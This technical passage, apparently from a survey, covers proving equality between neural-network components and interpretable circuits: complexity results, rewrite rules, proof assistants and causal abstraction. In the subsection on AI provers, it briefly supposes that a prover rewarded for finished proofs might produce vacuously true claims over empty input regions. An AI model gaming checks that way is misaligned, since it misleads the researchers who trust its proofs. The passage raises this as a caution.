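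In complexity theory, a yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. ("Short" and "quickly" mean that the proof's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Time that grows this way is called "polynomial time".) A question is in coNP if every "no" has such a proof. "Are these two ReLU networks equal?" is in coNP because an input on which they differ proves that the answer is "no", and anyone can check it by running both networks.

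A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other question in it. Nearly all researchers expect NP and coNP to differ. If they do, no coNP-complete question has short proofs for all of its "yes" answers.

### A logic puzzle inside a ReLU network

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that deciding equality is coNP-complete for ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for the variables satisfies every clause of a formula, such as "(not x₁) and (x₁ or x₂)".

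1. Let the network's inputs be x₁, …, xₙ, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. Give each clause a neuron that outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. For the two clauses above, these are ρ(x₁) and ρ(1 − x₁ − x₂).
3. For each variable, use a few more neurons to compute a function τ that is 0 at 0 and at 1 and negative everywhere else.
4. Output ρ(τ(x₁) + … + τ(xₙ) + ε − the sum of the clause neurons), with ε = 1/(n + 1).

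If an assignment satisfies the formula, the network outputs ε for that assignment. In the example, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 give 1/3. If no assignment satisfies it, the network outputs 0 for every real input. Proving that the network equals one that always outputs 0 therefore amounts to proving that the formula has no satisfying assignment.

Step 3 is necessary because the inputs can be fractions. For example, no assignment satisfies all four of the clauses "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not x₂", "not x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂", but every clause neuron outputs 0 at x₁ = x₂ = ½. At that point, τ is −½ for each variable, which is enough to keep the output at 0.

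If every pair of equal networks had a short proof by rewriting, every unsolvable puzzle would have a short proof that it is unsolvable, and NP would equal coNP. This holds for the Łukasiewicz axioms and for any other rules whose steps a computer can check quickly. Better rules may shorten many proofs, but they probably can't make every proof short.

### Easier and harder cases for ReLU

Networks with one hidden layer are much easier to compare. Each neuron bends along one flat boundary, where its ρ switches on. The test subtracts one network from the other, groups the neurons that share a boundary, and checks that the bends in each group cancel. If they do, the difference is a linear function plus a constant, and the last step is to check that it is zero. The test takes polynomial time. The two-neuron rule from Section 1 is the simplest example, because ρ(x) and −ρ(−x) both bend at 0 and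 their bends cancel.

Allowing a tolerance removes this advantage, although it makes the claim more likely to be true. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives a positive output. It is therefore hard to bound the difference between two such networks, although it is easy to check that the difference is zero. For ReLU networks in general, *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving agreement to within ε is coNP-complete.

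The difficulty comes from the exponential number of on and off combinations described in Section 3. As *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) explains, once we fix which neurons are on, only a linear program remains, and computers solve those in polynomial time. Only neurons that can switch within the claim's region add combinations, which is one reason verifiers do better on small regions.

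Networks with two hidden layers can also be easy to compare if the first hidden layer is no wider than the input and the weights have no special relations to each other. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* gives a polynomial-time test for this case. For most such networks, every other network of the same shape that computes the same function is a copy with its neurons reordered or rescaled. Whether a network is an exception depends only on the signs of the weights and biases in its second hidden layer. For example, the inputs to that layer come from ReLUs and can't be negative, so a neuron with only negative weights and a negative bias never switches on. Its weights can then change without affecting the network's output. With 20 neurons in each hidden layer, the exceptions make up less than 0.002% of the possible weights.

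Unfortunately, this is of little use for circuit claims, because exact claims are almost always false when the only networks that compute the same function are reordered or rescaled copies of each other. A network in this position can't equal a similar one with fewer neurons. If it did, we could add an unused neuron to the smaller network and give it any incoming weights, which would produce many networks with the same function that aren't reordered or rescaled copies of each other.

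### Quantum circuits

Comparing quantum circuits is also hard in general. *Identity check is QMA-complete* shows this for approximate equality. QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP, where the short proof is a quantum state and a quantum computer checks it. Here the proof would be a state on which the two circuits act differently. *Exact Non-identity check is NQP-complete* (2009) shows this for exact equality. NQP contains questions about whether a quantum computation has any chance of outputting "yes", however small, and two circuits can differ by an amount too small to measure in practice.

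How hard it is to compare two quantum circuits depends heavily on their gates. According to *Equivalence Checking of Quantum Circuits by Model Counting* (2024), comparing Clifford circuits is tractable, but adding T gates makes the problem hard even for circuits of constant depth. Engineers still check such circuits routinely. *Quantum Design Automation* (2025), a survey, calls equivalence checking a fundamental part of compilation and lists several methods for it, including tensor networks and model counting. Routine checking is possible because quantum circuits from a compiler rarely encode hard logic problems, as the benchmarks in Section 2 show.

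Turning a simplified ZX-diagram back into a quantum circuit is a separate problem, called circuit extraction. de Beaudrap, Kissinger and van de Wetering (2022), in *Circuit Extraction for ZX-diagrams can be #P-hard*, proved that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic puzzle, which is probably much harder than finding one. They encode the number of solutions in an angle:

1. Draw a ZX-diagram that takes n bits and computes whether they satisfy the formula.
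2. Put |0⟩ + |1⟩ on every input, which adds up the results for all 2ⁿ assignments. The output is N₀|0⟩ + N₁|1⟩, where N₁ assignments satisfy the formula and N₀ do not.
3. Use this output to control a gate on one more qubit. The whole diagram then stands for a rotation of that qubit by an angle α, with tan(α/2) = N₁/N₀.

With one solution and three non-solutions, α is about 37°. An extraction program would have to return a short list of gates on a single qubit. Multiplying their 2 × 2 matrices would give the angle, which gives the number of solutions.

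De Beaudrap and colleagues show that extracting a very accurate approximation is just as hard. *Constructing NP^#P-complete problems and #P-hardness of circuit extraction in phase-free ZH* (2024) extends the result to a related calculus without adjustable angles. But extraction is efficient for diagrams with a property called flow, which many ZX rewrites preserve.

Checking a circuit claim doesn't require extracting a circuit from a diagram, because the researcher supplies the circuit. Extraction could still become a problem if a tool simplified the diagram of a component and then had to turn the result back into a network. Like that result, the intermediate graphs in Section 3 are not always networks.

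### Finding the circuit in the first place

A researcher needs a circuit before there is anything to prove. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard it is to find one in a network of ordinary neurons. These are some of their results:

| Task | For given inputs | For every input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
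| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most u neurons to patch so that the network gives a target output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Decide whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a chosen group | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a circuit that gives the network's output and one neuron it can't do without | polynomial time | unknown |

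Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a circuit that works for every input?" These are probably harder than NP problems, because even checking one candidate circuit is a coNP question. Adolfi and colleagues also show that limiting the network's depth doesn't remove the difficulty. No efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, unless standard assumptions in complexity theory are wrong.

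The last row describes the quasi-minimal circuits of Section 6. Popular search methods test one part at a time and delete it if removing it barely changes the output. Adolfi and colleagues argue that these methods run too fast to be solving the hard problems and are better suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why the circuits they find often contain superfluous parts and fail on new inputs.

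Trained networks might have structure that makes the hard versions easy, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. For circuits that only have to work on given inputs, they suggest translating the problem into SAT, since SAT solvers often work well in practice even though SAT is hard in the worst case. That translation isn't available for circuits that must work on every input.

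### Networks with exponentials

An algorithm can always decide equality for ReLU networks if it has enough time, but it is uncertain whether any algorithm can do so for networks with exponentials. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. In the 1950s he asked whether one exists for statements that also include the exponential function.

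Tarski's question was still open when Isac, Zohar and colleagues connected it to neural networks in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023). They studied networks that may use ReLU, the smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh, and a logarithmic version of ReLU. They proved that an algorithm for verifying all such networks exists if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. *Verisig* (2018) had already shown that an algorithm exists for sigmoid networks if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

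Attention heads raise the same difficulty. If a head gives two positions the scores a and b, softmax gives the first a weight of

e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b−a)),

which is the sigmoid of a − b. In the other direction, softmax uses only exponentials, addition and division, so a positive answer to Tarski's question would also cover softmax.

A complete set of rewrite rules for such networks would give an algorithm for deciding equality. It would search in parallel for a rewrite proof and for an input on which the networks differ, and one search would have to succeed. If the networks also contain ReLU, the algorithm could also decide whether a bound holds, because ReLU(h(x)) equals 0 for every x exactly when h is never positive. Finding a complete set of rules for transformers therefore seems much harder than it was for ReLU networks.

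Particular equations can still have easy proofs. In Section 4, two attention layers were equal because their scores were equal, and the proof didn't depend on what softmax does to the scores. Allowing a tolerance also helps. Isac and colleagues note that the reachability problem, finding how high or low a network's output can go, is NP-complete if the answer may be off by ε. An algorithm can therefore solve it, though it may take exponential time.

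### What the checker can't guarantee by itself

Even if every step passes the check, the conclusion depends on a few things outside the proof.

The rules have to be sound, and it's easy to make mistakes when writing them for a computer. In Cailler and colleagues' translation of diagrams into formulas, one rule is that attaching plain wires to a diagram doesn't change it. If the rule allows attaching three wires to a diagram with two inputs, the prover can derive 2 = 3, and from that contradiction it can prove anything. They therefore added the condition that the numbers of wires match.

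The diagram has to represent the network that people run. If the program that builds the diagram from the stored weights transposes a table or skips a bias, the proof may be valid but about a different network. The implementation checkers in Section 8 look for this kind of mistake.

The arithmetic has to be exact or come with error bounds. Stored weights are fractions, so a checker can calculate with them exactly, but the numbers get longer. A 32-bit weight has up to 24 significant binary digits, and a product of twelve weights can have 288.

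Finally, the checker has to be correct. This is the easiest part to get right, because the checker doesn't search for a proof. For each step, the certificate gives a rule and a place in the diagram, and the checker confirms that the rule's left side is there and replaces it with the right side.

### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions and proofs, and a small core called the kernel checks every step. The best known are Lean and Coq (now called Rocq). VyZX, a Coq library, defines ZX-diagrams and the matrices they stand for, then proves rewrite rules from these definitions. Anyone who accepts the definitions and the kernel doesn't have to take those rules on trust.

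Automatic provers are less ready for this work. Cailler and colleagues developed their benchmarks as part of a project to certify that quantum circuits are equal, and they describe the provers' methods for producing certificates as immature. The provers had difficulty deciding whether two formulas describe the same drawing, even though this task is far easier in theory than the coNP-complete problems above. It reduces to checking whether two graphs have the same structure, and there is a fairly fast algorithm for that.

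*TorchLean* (2026) brings neural networks into Lean. A user defines a model once and uses the same graph to run it and to prove things about it, so users don't have to trust a separate export step. It includes the kind of bound propagation described in Section 6. It can also take bounds as a certificate, repeat the calculation for each node inside Lean, and accept the bounds only if they pass. This covers several of the trusted parts, but the certificates contain numerical bounds, not chains of rewrites that turn a component into a circuit.

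In *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*, Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk (2025) proved general theorems about these two older kinds of network in about 16,000 lines of Lean. A Hopfield network stores patterns and updates its neurons one at a time until nothing changes. While proving that it always settles, they found that the theorem needs a condition that textbooks leave out, which is that the order of updates must be fair. Otherwise the updates could skip some neuron forever and leave the network unsettled.

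Most of their definitions for Boltzmann machines use real numbers in a form that Lean can reason about but can't calculate with. This is a practical problem for circuit claims, because a proof about a trained network has to calculate with its weights. Such a proof would need fractions or intervals alongside the real numbers.

To start, a Lean library for rewriting ReLU networks would need only definitions for six kinds of box and proofs of a few dozen rules, most of them as short as the two-case proof in Section 1. Running it on millions of weights would be harder.

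### AI provers

AI systems can now write proofs that a proof assistant checks, which could greatly reduce the work of finding them. Writing such proofs by hand can take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years, for example.

An AI prover could help where a short proof exists but is hard to find. PyZX only applies rules that make a diagram smaller, while an AI prover could first make the diagram larger, or prove a useful intermediate equation and reuse it in many places. It could also follow a researcher's explanation of the network, as in the compact proofs in Section 6. The hardness results still apply to an AI prover, because it can't find a short proof where none exists.

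Success with software may not carry over to trained networks. Programmers usually have a reason to think their code works, and a proof can follow that reason, but nobody designed the weights of a trained network. Programmers can also fix a bug that makes the property false and then prove the property. Researchers explaining a network can't do this, because changing its weights until the circuit claim becomes true would give them a proof about a different network.

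A sound checker makes it safe to use an untrusted prover, because it rejects any wrong step, whoever wrote it. But it doesn't check whether the claim is the one people wanted. For example, a proof might show that a program can't crash with a memory error, but only on inputs up to a set size. A reader who missed that condition would think the proof covered larger inputs too.

A person has to read a circuit claim to check which component it concerns, what the circuit is, which inputs it covers and how much error it allows. If someone types the limits of the input region in the wrong order, requiring x to be at least 1 and at most −1, the region contains no inputs and every claim about the inputs in it is true. A prover trained to finish as many proofs as possible might learn to produce claims like this, so a person should settle the claim before the search begins.

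## Does proving equality show that the interpretation is right?

A proof of equality shows only that the component and the circuit give the same outputs. They may compute those outputs by different steps, so the interpretation could still be wrong. To support a claim about the steps, the proof must also record which values inside the component correspond to which values in the circuit, and it can't use rewrites that destroy this correspondence.

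### One function, several mechanisms

A network can add two whole numbers modulo 59 with the trigonometric method from Section 6. A lookup table that lists all 59 × 59 = 3,481 answers computes the same function. If both are drawn as diagrams and the rules are complete for those diagrams, there is a proof that turns one into the other. The existence of that proof shows only that the two compute the same function. A researcher who claimed that the network is a lookup table could therefore prove the two equal and still be wrong about how the network computes its answers.

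The two-neuron component from Section 1 has the same problem on a smaller scale. It computes ρ(x) − ρ(−x), which equals a bare wire. If we delete the second neuron, the output at x = −2 changes from −2 to 0, while positive inputs still pass through. Nothing we can delete from the wire has this effect, since deleting the whole wire gives 0 for every input. The wire therefore matches the intact component on every input but doesn't let us predict what happens when the second neuron is deleted.

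Researchers have proposed several conditions to add to equality.

### Requiring every diagram to be interpreted

Tull and colleagues propose rewrite explanations, which consist of equations between diagrams and a proof that derives the model's output from them by rewriting. Every wire and box in the equations must have a meaning that people understand. Without this condition, a trace of an input through hundreds of unlabelled neurons could count as an explanation.

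Their main example uses DisCoCirc, the kind of model from Section 7 in which each character in a story has a wire. In the example, Bob is in the kitchen, Claire in the garden, and Alice has followed Bob. The model has to work out where Alice is. Suppose the trained boxes satisfy two equations:

- After "A follows B", asking where A is gives the same answer as asking where B is.
- After "A is in B", asking where A is gives the location B.

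The first equation turns the question about Alice into a question about Bob, and the second turns that into "kitchen". Claire's wire never meets the other two, so it drops out. The proof shows why the model must answer correctly, and it works for any names and places that satisfy the equations. Training could encourage the model to satisfy such equations, or researchers could discover them after training. A designer could also build them in, for example by giving each character a separate location wire that "follows" copies.

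The black-box model in the loan example from Section 5 lacks this structure. Two true facts about it do not combine into a proof because the model has no shared state that connects them. They would combine in a model that reads text one phrase at a time and updates a running state. If "employed homeowner" leaves that model in nearly the same state as "reliable", whatever it computes next will also be nearly the same, within the error bounds of Section 5.

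Tull and colleagues' condition makes a proof understandable, which is useful, but an understandable proof can still describe steps that the network doesn't take. A lookup table meets the condition because entries such as "3 + 5 = 8" need no explanation. The two-neuron proof also meets it if we call the neurons the positive and negative parts of x, since the proof then states that a number is its positive part minus its negative part. Tull and colleagues also doubt that researchers will be able to label the parts of ordinary networks after training, because nothing makes a network use human concepts.

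### Preferring the shortest description

Gauderis and colleagues add a check on the labels. Their compositional interpretations consist of two mappings. I_S assigns an explanation to each part of the diagram, and I_C assigns an explanation to each function. The two must agree:

I_S = I_C ∘ ⟦·⟧.

An explanation of a part has to explain the function that part computes. A researcher can't call an attention head a "subject finder" because of where it sits in the diagram if the head computes something else.

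This excludes false labels, but it also means that two parts with the same function must get the same explanation. The lookup table and the trigonometric network have the same function, so if we draw each as a single box, we must explain them the same way. The difference between them appears only when we draw what is inside each box, so the explanation depends heavily on how we divide the network.

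Gauderis and colleagues choose a division by the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the account that takes the fewest bits to write down. The count includes the bits needed to describe the wiring and the function of each part, and the bits needed to relate those parts to human concepts. They also require that someone could reconstruct each part from its explanation to within ε, but this condition is too weak to bound the error of the whole (Section 5).

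A compressive refinement replaces boxes with diagrams of simpler boxes. The diagrams compute the same functions but take fewer bits to represent. Suppose a component takes 900 bits to represent and 50 to interpret. A refinement that takes 300 bits to represent and 200 to interpret reduces the total from 950 to 500. If its parts were so strange that interpreting them took 800 bits, the total would rise to 1,100, and the refinement would make the explanation worse. Gauderis and colleagues call this comparison the parsimony criterion.

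The formal results are modest. The paper proves that the total cost is an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation. It also proves the parsimony criterion, but this follows from the definition of the total by rearranging an inequality. A corollary says that every compressive refinement passes the criterion if the coding scheme gives shorter codes to representations that are easier to interpret. The corollary assumes this link between short and readable, which is what needs to be established. The paper states the hope behind it as a conjecture, the weak principle of explanatory optimism, which says roughly that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. The main text reports no experiment on a trained model.

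A preference for short descriptions can also lead to the wrong mechanism. Suppose a network has memorised all 3,481 sums. The formula "a + b modulo 59" computes the same function as a table of those sums and is much shorter. If the starting diagram is a single box, refinement can replace that box with the formula, even though the network looks the sums up instead of calculating them.

Starting from individual neurons would prevent this, because a refinement replaces each box separately and must preserve that box's function. But it would also rule out the two-neuron rule, since no arrangement of plain wires computes ρ. The method therefore needs a starting diagram that divides the network in roughly the right places.

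### Equality that survives interventions

Causal abstraction requires the circuit and the network to agree even after someone changes values inside them. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, so that explanations don't become "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) expresses the theory in string diagrams. One example, taken from earlier work, concerns 99 people voting on a petition. A detailed model has a variable for each voter. A simpler model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and keeps only the number of "yes" votes in each. If an experimenter fixes all the votes in the first group so that 20 are "yes", the matching change in the simpler model is to set that group's count to 20. Both models then agree on whether the petition passes.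 If the experimenter fixes only one person's vote and leaves the other 32 in the group to respond to the campaign's advertisements, the simpler model has no matching change.

In general, the low-level variables fall into separate groups, and a map τ turns the values in each group into the value of one high-level variable. Let Q_L be a run of the low-level model under some intervention and Q_H the matching run of the high-level model. In the notation of Section 1, the condition is

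Q_L ; τ = τ ; Q_H.

Running the detailed model and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then running the simple model.

By this standard, a bare wire is a good account of the two-neuron component. We can put the neurons h₁ = ρ(x) and h₂ = ρ(−x) in one group, with τ(h₁, h₂) = h₁ − h₂. If we set the neurons to 5 and 3, the component outputs 2, and setting the wire to 2 has the same effect. This works for every pair of values, including pairs that no input produces. The condition doesn't cover deleting one neuron while the other keeps running, because that sets only part of the group. The wire correctly describes what the pair does together, but a researcher who wants to predict the effect of deleting a single neuron needs a circuit that keeps the neurons separate.

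The usual condition compares complete runs of the two models. Lorenz and Tull introduce a stricter one, which matches each box of the high-level model with a diagram of low-level boxes and requires the equation to hold for every pair. In the simplest case, τ changes nothing and each high-level box must equal its low-level diagram. Rewriting proves this kind of equation, so one could prove such a claim box by box. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions meet the stricter condition.

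### How much translation to allow

In trained networks, a high-level value often doesn't have its own group of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Earlier experiments had found no groups of neurons that held the intermediate results, but did find these results after rotating the activations, which means using certain weighted sums of neurons as the variables instead of individual neurons.

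If we allow translations more complicated than a rotation, we can find an algorithm where few people would say it exists. Geiger and colleagues describe a small logic circuit that computes the final answer, d₂, from all four objects in one step. It also compares the first pair but never uses the result, d₁. Both values are 1 for "same" and 0 for "different". The circuit never compares the second pair separately, but we can recover that comparison by checking whether d₁ equals d₂. With this translation, the circuit contains every variable of the two-step algorithm.

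The interventions also match, though they are odd because they involve rebuilding part of the circuit. To imitate setting the first comparison to "same", the experimenter has to fix d₁ at 1 and also replace the box that computes d₂ with one that compares only the second pair.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is general. If the translation may be any invertible function on each layer, then every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task, even when the test uses only internal values that the network can actually produce. The theorem has five assumptions:

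- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs always lead to different states in each layer.
- In each layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly speaking, each layer's state identifies the input, so the translation can recover the input and do the algorithm's work itself.

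Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. They trained translations and measured how often the network's output after an intervention matched the algorithm's prediction. On the task with two pairs, rotations worked less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which could suggest that the intermediate results belong to the early layers. But flexible translations worked almost perfectly in every layer, and they matched the prediction over 80% of the time on networks with random weights.

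The team then tested Pythia language models on the task from Section 1, completing sentences with the right name. The algorithm they tested starts by determining the order in which the names appear. A flexible translation aligned it perfectly with untrained models, which can't do the task. For the model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer translation gave nearly perfect alignment at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Rotations gave nearly perfect alignment only at the end of training.

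In one experiment, however, the team tested the translation on names that it had not met in training, and it failed.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any translation, because the translation in principle gives an experimenter control over the network. But they deny that every such claim explains something. A good explanation should predict what the network does on new inputs or after further training, and a contrived translation is unlikely to do so. The failure on new names fits this view. They also write that Sutter and colleagues' flexible translations could not be learned, but in the two-pair experiments this is true of only one of the three algorithms, for which accuracy stayed near 50%.

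Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation matters, but they see no principled way to decide how complex a translation may be. They recommend rotations only where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Testing on new inputs seems the better guide because it doesn't require knowing this in advance, though it can't prove that the choice of translation is right.

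The theorem has a direct counterpart in rewriting. For any invertible function φ, a wire equals φ followed by φ⁻¹, so replacing one with the other is sound. If the rule allows every invertible φ, we can insert an elaborate computation into the middle of a network and then read an algorithm off it. Restricting φ to rotations blocks the construction behind the theorem.

### Many perfect circuits in one network

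Even with simple mappings, a network can have many explanations that pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive or. It had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for them to try every subgraph. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all the test data with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had about 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fitted their activations, making 45,543 in total.

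They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interventions. The search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so interventions alone didn't rule out either one.

The number grows quickly with network size. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network then had fewer spare neurons. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

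These counts make the explanations seem a little more at odds than they are. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network with redundant parts may well run the same algorithm twice. All 85 circuit claims are true as statements about outputs, and they conflict only if each is supposed to describe the only way the network computes its answer.

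Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that more than one explanation can pass the same tests. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network can use any explanation that allows it. If the aim is to find a single correct mechanism, current tests are too weak, and choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. A proof by rewriting would not help either if it proved only that each circuit has the right outputs.

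### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare whole families of networks to avoid choosing a single circuit. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can then ask whether two models work the same way without having to describe how they work.

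Nobody can list every implementation, so their algorithm, Congruity, samples them. It makes variants of a model by changing parts that have no effect on the task, on the assumption that this leaves the interpretation alone. It measures how different two models are by how badly a linear map turns the internal activations of one into those of the other. Each round asks two questions:

1. Is a variant of model 1 at least as close to another variant of model 1 as it is to a variant of model 2?
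2. Is a variant of model 2 at least as close to another variant of model 2 as it is to a variant of model 1?

If s is the number of "yes" answers in n rounds, the score is 1 − |s/n − 1|. When the models share an interpretation, each answer should be equally likely to be "yes" or "no", so s is about n and the score is about 1. When they work differently, each variant is closer to its own family, so every answer is "yes", s is 2n, and the score is 0.

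Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs hardly distinguished them. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

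Next they compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not say why. If the method is reliable, a researcher could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the interpretation to one with 2.8 billion.

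Congruity gives statistical evidence, and it depends on earlier work to identify the parts that don't matter. Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect the similarity of activations to the equivalence of interpretations. If two interpretations are nearly equivalent, the models' activations must be similar, up to error terms. The converse is weaker, because similar activations imply similar interpretations only up to the amount by which implementations of the same interpretation can differ, and that amount is large for a vague interpretation.

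Their definition does suggest a way to use rewriting. A set of rewrite rules also defines a family, which consists of all the diagrams that the rules can reach from a given one. If the rules are complete, the family contains every diagram with the same function, including the lookup table, but using fewer rules can limit it to diagrams that work in the same way. The rules therefore need to be incomplete for this purpose, although incompleteness was a defect in the earlier sections.

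### What the proof has to record

Rewrites differ in what they do to the values inside a network:

| Rewrite | Effect on internal values |
| --- | --- |
| Reorder the neurons in a layer | every value stays the same and moves to a new place |
| Multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by λ | the neuron's value is multiplied by λ |
| Merge two identical computations | two values that were always equal become one |
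| Replace ρ(x) − ρ(−x) with a wire | the two neurons' values disappear, but their difference remains |
| Collapse several layers into one formula | all the values between the layers disappear |

Most researchers would probably agree that the first two leave the mechanism unchanged and that the last can destroy it. Whether the cases in between preserve the mechanism depends on the purpose of the interpretation. For example, after merging two identical computations, we can no longer examine what happens when only one of them fails. A circuit claim should therefore state which rewrites its proof may use, just as it states the input region and the tolerance.

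The proof can also show which interventions the claim covers. Suppose an internal wire lies outside every pattern that an exact proof replaces. Cut this wire in the original diagram and attach a constant to the loose end. All the patterns are still there, so the same chain of rewrites still works, and it ends in the circuit with the same wire cut and the same constant attached. The two diagrams therefore agree on all inputs even after someone fixes that value. (If a rule holds only for a certain range of values, the constant has to keep them within that range.)

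In the four-neuron network from Section 1, for example, the proof removed h₁ and h₂ but kept h₃, giving the circuit y = ρ(a − 2b + 3h₃ − 1). At a = 1 and b = 2, setting h₃ to 5 gives ρ(0 − 3 + 15 − 1) = 11 in the original network and ρ(−3 + 15 − 1) = 11 in the circuit. Setting h₁ to 5 changes the original output from 2 to 7, but the circuit has no h₁ to set, so the same comparison can't be made. The proof therefore supports claims about h₃ and the difference h₁ − h₂, but not about h₁ alone.

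Two proofs of the same equation can therefore support different claims. A proof that reduces both diagrams to a normal form may rewrite everything between the inputs and the outputs, in which case it shows only that the diagrams compute the same function. If a proof changes only a few small patterns, most wires stay in place, and it also shows that the diagrams agree under interventions on those wires. A checker can work out from the certificate which wires survive, because each step records the rule and where it was applied.
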